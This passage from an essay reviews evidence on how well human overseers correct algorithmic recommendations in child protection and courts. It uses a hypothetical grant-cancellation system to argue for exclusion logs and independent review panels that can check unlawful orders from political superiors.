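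The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial of real child protection work, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Workers decided what to investigate in 4,681 cases, some with an algorithm's help. Giving workers the algorithm reduced hospital admissions of children for injuries by 21%. They shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm, and Grimon and Mills estimate that people and software together would do better than software alone.

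The evidence on judges is harder to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and others in which people often overrode the software. Judges who followed a recommendation weren't necessarily deferring to it, since they may have reached the same decision alone. Overriding the software can also lead to worse decisions. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, though another study in the review found a group of judges who did better.

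People may also object to the wrong recommendations. Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). People also relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly, according to research cited in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025). A grants officer who has to approve the forty cancellations and two hundred honest letters in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each.

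These studies measure whether people correct a system's mistakes or biases. None of them tested whether participants would stop an unlawful order from their own superiors. In the grant case the system makes no mistake, since it produces the letters the deputy wants. An official who is excellent at catching bad predictions could still approve forty letters that each cite a real late report.

To see what is wrong, she would need to know which grantees the system left out. Niu proposes that systems keep a record of the material they found but excluded, with a standard reason for each exclusion. From such a record, she might learn that three hundred other organisations had also filed late reports and kept their money. She would learn much more from that than from another explanation of why one letter passed.

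Making approvers better informed wouldn't answer Livermore's objection in The Regulatory Review that people who each work alone don't amount to an institution. Costa Silveira's experiment in Brazil gives him some support, since officials were more willing to resist openly when colleagues backed them. Schmitz and Bryson similarly want agencies to keep a staff large, independent and varied enough to cope with crises and remember how things work. Keeping that staff would give up some of the savings expected from automation.

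*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several conditions for useful oversight: overseers should know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, be shown its limits when they make a decision, and suffer no career penalty for slowing things down. The 8,000 senior American officials whom the president can now dismiss at will lack that last protection when the system is doing what he wants.

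An agency could combine these ideas in a small panel that sees all forty cancellations together, along with the original instruction and the record of excluded cases. If each of five members had a 20% chance of refusing, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, slightly more than the 64% for twenty officials who each had a 5% chance. The true figure would differ because people who meet and talk don't decide independently. The panel could do its work in a couple of days. To keep it from vetoing lawful policy, the president could be allowed to overrule it, but only in writing, as British ministers do when officials object to poor value for money. For an unlawful order, the panel's objection would have to stop the action until a court ruled. A president could still pack the panel with loyalists unless the law protected its members from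 dismissal, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far Congress may protect officials below the head of an agency.
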